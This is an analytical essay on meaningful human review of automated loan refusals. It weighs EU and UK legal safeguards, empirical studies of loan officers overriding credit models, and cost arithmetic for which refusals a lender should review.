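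Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs very accurately. It relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The German bank's income rule has the same fault. The bank asks about income to find out whether the applicant can repay. A system that tracked this purpose would refuse the man if he could not repay and approve him if he could. The actual system refuses him either way, because it responds to his salary, as the other software responded to snow. For most applicants, salary is a good guide to whether they can repay, so the bank's average results could look excellent.

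A system can misjudge one applicant and still be under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that systems may work with probabilities, and that people must decide how reliable a system has to be. The 160 wrong refusals in the example of 1,000 applicants are therefore compatible with control. A rule that misjudges nearly every early retiree is harder to defend, because the failure is systematic and managers could correct it.

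The account leaves open whose reasons count. In the invented case of the bank that secretly penalised small loans, the software did what the managers wanted, so it tracked their reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results, since they regard human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. The same problem arises with the woman who missed four car payments. The software tracks the lender's interest in profit, but whether it tracks all the relevant reasons depends on how much her interest in a loan should count. People who disagree about the cut-off will also disagree about how much weight to give her interest.

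Tracing fails in the severance case if only the IT staff know what the form leaves out and only the managers feel responsible for refusals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. A bank that names someone to answer for refusals must therefore also teach that person what the system cannot handle.

They also suggest changing a system's surroundings when the system can't handle them. A self-driving car that is unsafe around cyclists might remain under control if it had its own lane. A bank could keep its automated process for applicants with ordinary salaries and add a question to the form asking whether the applicant's income is about to change or comes from something other than a salary. Anyone who answered yes would go to an analyst. The man's answer would therefore send him to a person, even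 though the software would have classed him as a clear refusal.

Even a system that meets both conditions will misjudge some people. The account gives them no right to have the decision reviewed, but European and British law give some of them that right.

### Safeguards in the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive

If a company automates a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22(3) of the GDPR obliges the company to let the person, at a minimum, express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human at the company intervene. If a law authorises the automated decision instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

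The article doesn't specify what the human must do, see or know. The right to contest a decision makes little sense unless someone can change it, so the one-minute confirmation would probably fall short if the employee couldn't change the decision. But, like the GDPR's right to an explanation, these safeguards don't cover an application that an officer has properly assessed, even if the officer made a mistake.

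The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), is broader in this respect. The rights in Article 18(8) apply whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid them by having an officer make the final decision. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give the lender their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision.

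The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, but not to mortgages or other loans for buying property. The man with the severance pay wanted to buy a flat, so he would have to rely on the GDPR. If he had wanted to borrow the same amount for a new kitchen, he could also have used the directive, up to its limit of €100,000. Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains that the directive removes the old €200 minimum and covers some interest-free and instalment credit. It therefore gives a right to review for many small purchases but not for home loans, where the case for review is strongest.

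A directive generally binds private lenders only through national law, and many governments missed the 20 November 2025 deadline to adopt the necessary laws. The European Commission sent warnings to 23 of the 27 member states in January 2026. On 1 October it gave 16 of them two more months, after which it could take them to the CJEU and ask for financial penalties (Infobae, *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas*, 2026).

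Some countries on that list did have rules. Ireland's regulations took effect on 20 November, and Boursorama's *Crédit à la consommation* (2026) describes a French order and two decrees that apply from the same date. Spain had a draft law that the government had not finally approved by 1 October. Portugal was further behind. ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo* (2026), a commentary published before the rules took effect, reported no known draft law there and noted that a Portuguese consumer could not invoke the directive directly against a private lender. Courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could.

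Austria, which was not among the 16, has a new Consumer Credit Act that restricts automated decision-making and took effect on 20 November, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026). If the same software refuses two people the same car loan on the same day, they could thus have different rights to a review, depending on which country they live in.

### The AI Act's delayed duty

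The EU's AI Act takes a different approach by applying its human oversight rules before a system produces any decision about an applicant. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or override their results, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. The lender must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

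These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

Even then, the Act may not apply to the German bank's system. It isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which is how the interviewees described the bank's system. Where Article 14 does apply, it requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it does not itself entitle a refused applicant to have someone reconsider the application.

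### Britain's move to permission

Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally allowed significant decisions to be automated, with safeguards. The previous rule prohibited this, with exceptions. A British lender no longer needs a contract, a law or the applicant's consent to automate such a decision, and can rely on its own legitimate interests. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. The lender must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

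The change matters less to most applicants than it may seem, because European lenders can already automate many loan decisions under the contract exception. But it makes the safeguards more important, and therefore also what counts as human involvement. In draft guidance published on 31 March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog on data protection law, the ICO expects reviewers to have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement in its decisions, because the designer finishes before any real case arises. Approving a model and its cut-off would presumably not count either.

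The draft also excludes from the provisions systems that merely apply rules set by people, such as a shop's system that declines certain types of payment card. A bank's rule of refusing everyone without a salary is only weakly comparable, because the bank uses salary to judge whether a particular person can repay, while the card rule involves no assessment of the customer. If a bank successfully argued that its rule was equally mechanical, the simplest and crudest lending rules would escape the safeguards.

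Many employers told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that the software was often making the decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO spoke to a little over 30 employers, all of them volunteers, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the problem is. When a bank calls a red light a "recommendation", the same question arises of whether a person is really making the decision.

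The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May. In mid-June the ICO still presented the text as a draft and planned to withdraw the earlier guidance only after finishing the new version, so the final criteria may differ.

### Five questions about a review

None of these laws sets out a full test of whether an individual review was meaningful. Taken together with the four conditions for responsibility and the idea of tracing, they suggest five questions:

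1. Can the reviewer change the result without needing permission or risking a penalty for it?
2. Does the reviewer have information beyond the score, including anything the applicant has sent?
3. Does the reviewer have time to read it?
4. Does the reviewer know what the system leaves out, and enough about lending to judge whether it matters?
5. Does the reviewer record a reason that refers to the facts of the case?

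The loan officer would fail on the first three counts, because she had 160 refusals to confirm in an eight-hour shift, saw no letters and faced questions if she overrode too many. Competence would not have made up for this, since even if she had known all about early retirees, she could not have known that this applicant was one.

The bank could make better use of the same working day by reviewing refusals only when applicants ask. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour and one in ten refused applicants asks for one. The 160 refusals would then lead to 16 reviews, which would take the same eight hours as signing all 160. The other 144 applicants would get no review, however, and some of them would have had good grounds for one. The bank could reduce that loss by inviting new facts in every refusal letter and by paying for a few more hours to review a random sample of the refusals nobody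 disputes.

A recorded reason shows more reliably than a signature that someone read the file. "No current income, refusal confirmed" only repeats the red light, while "severance pay covers the instalments until the pension starts in ten months, loan approved" could come only from someone who had read the severance agreement. An officer could still copy a standard phrase or invent a reason afterwards, so the bank would need to compare a sample of the notes with the files. The notes would also be useful for monitoring. If 40 of them in one year mentioned severance pay, the head of lending would know that the form needed another field.

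## Whether human review catches errors

A reviewer with the authority, information, time and knowledge to judge an application can still judge it badly. She might confirm the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid, or reverse a correct refusal and leave the bank with a default and the borrower with a debt he can't pay. Review improves a lender's decisions only if the good loans it adds are worth more than the defaults it adds.

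### How good a reviewer has to be

In the example of 10,000 applicants, the model refused 1,230 people, of whom 630 would have repaid and 600 would have defaulted. Suppose an employee reviews all these refusals and reverses 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. Her review seems useful, because she is three times as likely to approve someone who would repay as someone who would default.

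The reviewer corrects 189 wrong refusals but adds 60 defaults. The bank earns €800 on each repaid loan and loses €5,000 on each default, so it gains €151,200 and loses €300,000. Her reviews cost the bank €148,800, or about €790 per corrected refusal, excluding her salary.

Let *a* be the share of wrong refusals she reverses and *b* the share of right ones. Review pays for itself when

630 × *a* × 800 > 600 × *b* × 5,000

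This requires *a* to be about six times *b*. If she reverses 30 per cent of the wrong refusals, she can reverse only about 5 per cent of the right ones.

A bank might accept a loss of €790 per rescue out of concern for its applicants, but the 60 who default may be harmed. If the harm is €2,000 each, the total cost rises to €268,800, or about €1,420 per rescue. Losing a home may well do more than €2,000 of harm, but a mortgage that goes bad also costs the lender more than €5,000.

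The number of reversals is a poor measure of review quality. This employee reverses 249 refusals, about 20 per cent. A colleague who reversed 249 at random would have the same reversal rate, but would approve only about 128 people who would repay, add about 121 defaults and cost the bank roughly half a million euros.

### Bankers who saw only what the software saw

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested whether professionals correct an AI system's recommendations. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission, used a trust game in place of real lending, with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each loan was 100 points, worth €4.30, and would grow to 300 points once an applicant received it. Applicants decided in advance how many of the 300 to give back, choosing 108 on average.

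The researchers then trained two AI systems to predict who would repay the most. The "generic" system used the applicant's age, education, income, interview score, sex and nationality, and tended to give men and Germans better grades. The "fair" system left out sex and nationality. The researchers built a similar pair for hiring, where applicants had to add up numbers quickly.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some with the fair system and some with the generic one. Those with a system saw its grades for each applicant and learned whether it took sex and nationality into account. Their pay depended on how much a chosen applicant gave back or, in hiring, on how many sums the applicant got right.

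The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when two applicants' overall grades differed by two levels, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. The table shows the average number of points that applicants in the banking half repaid on a loan of 100.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
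| Applicants the bankers chose | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 115 | 120 |

The bankers who worked alone did no better than random choice, and access to an AI system did not help. If they had followed the generic system, they would have made a profit of about 20 on 100 points instead of 10. The true advantage was probably smaller, because the researchers trained the systems on the same 528 people and kept no separate test group.

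The professionals did not filter out discrimination either. Without AI, the two professions together favoured women and Germans, although the bankers alone showed no clear preference for either. The generic system led the professionals to favour men instead and to choose Italians less often. The fair system removed the gender preference, but German professionals still favoured Germans. Having trained staff would therefore not have justified using the generic system, and a bank using a fair system would still have needed to check how staff used it.

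Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether accurate advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate. Suppose a man's work is worth 6 and a woman's 7, and the employer hires a woman only if she is better by at least 2. Without help, he misjudges them as 5 and 8 and hires her. An accurate system tells him 6 and 7, so he hires the man. The researchers found no sign of this effect. People's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

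The trust game is a limited model of lending. Real borrowers often default because they lose their job or fall ill, while every applicant in the game could afford to repay and only had to decide whether to. The bankers had the same data as the software, with no documents to read and nobody to question. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a second look at the same data adds little, but it can't show what happens when a reviewer has further evidence, such as a severance agreement.

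### Following too much and too little

Two opposite habits can spoil a review. Automation bias, or unchecked trust in the machine, makes reviewers confirm wrong refusals, which lowers *a* in the arithmetic above. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, makes them reverse correct refusals, which raises *b*.

In their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The professionals followed strong recommendations 55 per cent of the time, which certainly looks like aversion. But the grades pushed their choices towards men and Germans, so the advice influenced them enough to spread the system's bias, though not enough to pass on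 most of its accuracy.

People don't follow advice at a fixed rate. The professionals followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own, and overrode the fair one in favour of the kind of applicant they liked. An officer who distrusts applicants from a certain district might accept every red light the system gives people who live there and question the red lights it gives everyone else. She would defer to the system in some cases and override it in others, and her overall override rate could look normal.

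The way a bank treats mistakes can encourage staff to rely on the system too much or too little. Züger and colleagues note that staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. They also found that even experts directly involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated what the technology could do. Many interviewees, however, regarded human expertise as central and superior to the system, which could lead them to override it too readily.

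Asking staff how much they rely on the software won't reveal how much they follow it. In the Commission's experiment, people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Participants also rated the two systems as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which one took sex and nationality into account.

Telling officers to trust the software less would reduce automation bias but make aversion worse. Having them examine the advice before accepting or rejecting it is more promising. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment on loan evaluation and warns that people can turn into "human borgs" or become totally averse to algorithms. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview with Lu, reports that loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate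 the AI's recommendations critically. Unlike the bankers in the trust game, these officers judged real loan applications.

### When lenders let people adjust the model

Evidence from working lenders is more favourable to human judgement, but only for some borrowers. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. All 428 suppliers in their experiment used Credit2B, a company whose model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, also received a slider to raise or lower the limit based on what they knew.

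The suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payments in their portfolios fell by 13 per cent more than in the other group. Almost all of the gain came from privately owned customers with no social media accounts. For privately owned customers with accounts, the suppliers without the slider did just as well, perhaps because the model could already find enough information about them.

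The slider made payment worse among customers that many suppliers competed for. Suppliers with the slider also saw a larger rise in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports lower credit risk and more orders.

Suppliers without the slider could already depart from the recommended limits, and often did, so the experiment compared more discretion with less rather than people with a machine. Trade credit also differs from a bank loan, because the lender earns money on the goods and charges no interest, and two months is a short time to observe defaults. One of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Even so, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of careful lenders with careless ones.

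Chen and colleagues provide more recent data on overrides from a Chinese small-business lender, whose officers see the AI system's recommendation, talk to the applicant online for about half an hour and then decide. The researchers estimate that the officers earned more than the system's terms would have on 52 per cent of the loans they approved in 2024. The officers still did slightly worse on average, because a minority of their loans went very badly. With the most extreme cases trimmed, their results ranged from 27 percentage points below the system's to 11 points above, as a share of the amount lent.

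The researchers read the officers' written comments to see what information the officers had added. One officer noted that the applicant's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another noted that a business paid its suppliers with credit from another company, details of which were missing from its online credit report. Officers did better when their comments were longer or covered topics like family support, suppliers or the background to a lawsuit.

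Loan officers did worse when they had personal ties to the applicant or to the colleague who brought in the application. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. Losses were larger still when the borrower had loans elsewhere or was in an industry the officer didn't know. Fatigue, which the researchers judged by the busiest hours and the half-hour before dinner, had a small effect.

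Difficult cases and fatigue accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation in results that the researchers' statistical model covered, personal ties and targets for 14 per cent, and the extra information for only 10 per cent. In this company the obstacles to good judgement mattered more than the officers' main advantage, but management could remove some of them. After the lender began to count defaults explicitly in officers' evaluations in July 2024, the extra information helped more and most of the conflicts of interest did less damage. Difficult cases and fatigue did more damage, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

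The extra information was especially valuable when officers approved a loan that the system had recommended refusing. But the sample contains only approved loans, so it doesn't show how many sound applicants the officers turned away.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company that tested what reviewers need to be helpful. Evaluators made better decisions when they received both a large amount of information about the applicant and an explanation of the machine's assessment. Lu's summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, adds that human involvement under these conditions significantly reduced defaults compared with decisions by the machine alone. The combination led evaluators to reconsider and to connect newly available facts with others they had overlooked, which sometimes corrected the machine's mistake. It also narrowed the gap between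 men and women.

Vaccaro and colleagues, as summarised by Wilson and colleagues, reviewed over a hundred studies and found that people and AI together performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where it was not. Human review of loan decisions is therefore likely to become less useful as lenders' models improve, unless the reviewer brings something the model lacks.

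### What the reviewer has to know

A reviewer needs information that separates wrong refusals from right ones if she is to be six times as likely to reverse a wrong one. Suppose that 50 of the 1,230 refused applicants are early retirees living on severance pay until their pensions start, and that 48 of them would repay. A reviewer who reads their documents approves all 50 and confirms every other refusal. She has reversed 7.6 per cent of the wrong refusals and 0.3 per cent of the right ones, which makes her about 23 times as likely to reverse a wrong one. The bank gains €28,400 without her having to identify the two who would default.

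By contrast, the woman who missed four car payments after overspending has a 25 per cent risk of default, and her file contains everything there is to know. If a reviewer approved four applicants like her, on average three would repay and one would default, for a loss of €2,600. The reviewer's sympathy or experience would reduce that loss only if it helped identify which of the four would default.

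Evidence from medicine is similar. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that an AI system's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did.

The bankers whom Züger and colleagues interviewed valued human involvement for similar reasons. The adviser who described the severance case thought a human had to assess it because an AI could not yet do so. The banker who recalled the parents on parental leave said that "a little bit of human touch" allowed decisions outside the norm. In both cases, an employee understood something about the household's income that could not be recorded on the form.

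Other interviewees put more faith in experience in general. An expert in credit risk said that someone with ten years in the job knows very quickly where to look. That may be true, but a quick judgment isn't necessarily accurate, and the officer who turned down a customer because of an old default in the same line of business was also using experience. The adviser who told that story thought a machine's lack of this subjective "flavor" could be an advantage or a disadvantage.

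A financial researcher told Züger and colleagues of a lender that will refuse a consumer loan if the employee has a bad gut feeling, even though everything looks good. In the example, the model approved 8,370 people who would repay and 400 who would default. If an employee's gut feeling leads her to turn down 10 per cent of the future defaulters and 3 per cent of the others, she prevents 40 defaults but refuses 251 people who would have repaid. The bank roughly breaks even, so her refusals benefit only the 40 people she kept out of debt.

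An applicant would also find a reviewer's instinct harder to dispute than a specific claim, such as that his severance pay is too small. A bank could reasonably let a reviewer ask for another document on a hunch, but require a stated fact before anyone changes an approval to a refusal.

### Which refusals to review

A lender need not review every refusal. The required ratio of six is an average over all 1,230, and it varies with the applicant's risk. For an applicant with default risk *p*, the ratio is

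6.25 × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where 6.25 is the €5,000 loss divided by the €800 gain. At a risk of 20 per cent, a reviewer needs to be only about 1.6 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one. At 60 per cent, she needs to be more than nine times as likely.

Suppose that 400 of the refused applicants are fairly close to the cut-off, with an average default risk of 20 per cent, so that 320 would repay and 80 would default. Of the other 830, 310 would repay and 520 would default. The employee who reverses 30 per cent of wrong refusals and 10 per cent of right ones makes the bank €36,800 on the first group but loses it €185,600 on the second. She is equally skilled in both groups, but the second contains far more people who would default if she approved them.

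Appeals are another way to select cases for review. Suppose 120 refused applicants appeal with new facts, and 90 of them would repay. Because the reviewer can check their documents, she reverses 60 per cent of the wrong refusals and 10 per cent of the right ones. The table compares these arrangements with one in which the first employee reviews one refusal in ten, picked at random. Each review costs €30 in staff time.

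| Refusals reviewed | Number | Sound applicants rescued | Defaults added | Gain or loss after staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,230 | 189 | 60 | −€185,700 |
| Close to the cut-off | 400 | 96 | 8 | +€24,800 |
| On appeal | 120 | 54 | 3 | +€24,600 |
| Random tenth | 123 | 19 | 6 | −€18,600 |

Reviewing every decision rescues the most people but costs the most. Reviewing only doubtful cases looks much better, though the table probably overstates its benefit because it assumes that the employee judges all cases equally well. In the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues, human underwriters did worse than the software on the riskier, more complex loans, and the Chinese officers also did worse on complex applications. A lender that refers its doubtful files to staff may therefore be sending them the work they do least well. Staff need an advantage over the software on these files,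 though a small one is enough.

Doubtful-case review also misses the man with the severance pay, because the system classes him as a clear refusal. An appeal would catch his case if he knew what to dispute. But appeals only help people who ask for one, and in the example 540 of the 630 people wrongly refused never do. Some applicants who would default may also tell a convincing story. If the reviewer believed them as often as the others and reversed 60 per cent of the refusals in both groups, the bank would lose €46,800 before staff costs. She should therefore ask for proof, and the bank should make it easy to provide without an accountant or a lawyer.

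Reviewing a random sample of refusals costs money and corrects few wrong refusals, but it lets the lender test its reviewers' judgement. When a reviewer reverses a refusal, the lender makes the loan and later sees whether the borrower repays. If the reviewer is only breaking even, about 13.8 per cent of these loans will default. For the employee in the example, the rate would be 24 per cent, since 60 of her 249 reversals default. One sample of 123 refusals would produce only about 25 loans, too few to tell these rates apart. Twelve such samples would produce about 300 loans, of which about 72 would default at her rate and about 41 at the break-even rate.

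To learn how many creditworthy applicants the reviewer missed, the lender would also have to lend to some of the people whose refusals she confirmed, and a hundred such loans would lose about €239,000. It can test her more cheaply by adding invented files for which it already knows the right decision, such as one for an early retiree with ample savings.

A mixture of approaches is probably best. A lender could let everyone it refuses appeal, refer applications near the cut-off to staff for as long as the loans they approve perform well enough, and use a small random sample to check both. A lender with a poor model would refuse more people who would repay, so even an average reviewer could help.

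### Whether weak review is worse than none

Review that catches few errors may do harm beyond the cost of the extra defaults. Ben Green made this case in a 2022 article about government algorithms, which Wilson and colleagues quote at length. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules that require human oversight assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
2. There is no empirical evidence that requiring oversight improves decisions.
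3. The requirement nevertheless reassures the public and appears to satisfy legal and philosophical principles.
4. It therefore helps to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

If Green is right, a refused applicant could be worse off with an ineffective reviewer than with none. People might press a lender that has no reviewer to prove that its model works, but a lender that has one can point to that employee instead. The Commission's experiment supports this concern. The professionals knew the system was discriminatory and could reject every recommendation, but the system's bias still affected their choices.

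The second premise is too strong as a general claim about lending, because the experiments with trade creditors, microloan evaluators and loan officers all found that people can improve on a model under some conditions. But the researchers designed those conditions. A legal rule that merely requires a person to be present would not provide the extra information, the explanations or the encouragement to question the model's advice, so the results don't support such a rule.

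Another reply is that a government agency may need the appearance of oversight before it can use an algorithm, whereas a private lender often doesn't. An American bank can use software to reject applicants without promising that anyone will look at their files, so dropping human review would remove a remedy without stopping the bank from using the software. This reply is weaker in Europe, where a lender can avoid the restrictions on automated decisions by showing that a person was meaningfully involved, and so has a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do.

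*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends that oversight move from relying on individual reviewers to a wider system, with clear guidelines on when to override, data for staff on their own performance and possible biases, and continuous monitoring of the decisions that people and AI make together. Professionals interviewed after the experiment had asked for guidance on when to override, and complained that without feedback they couldn't tell whether their final decisions had been right. Guidance from the employer may not be enough, though, because they also said they would generally put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

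Green's criticism applies most strongly when a lender cites its human reviewers as proof that the model is sound. It applies less to appeals, which give an applicant with new facts a chance to correct one decision, whether the model is good or bad. A lender that claims human review does more than this should have to publish how many refusals its staff reverse, how many of those borrowers repay, and whether the reversals favour one group over another.
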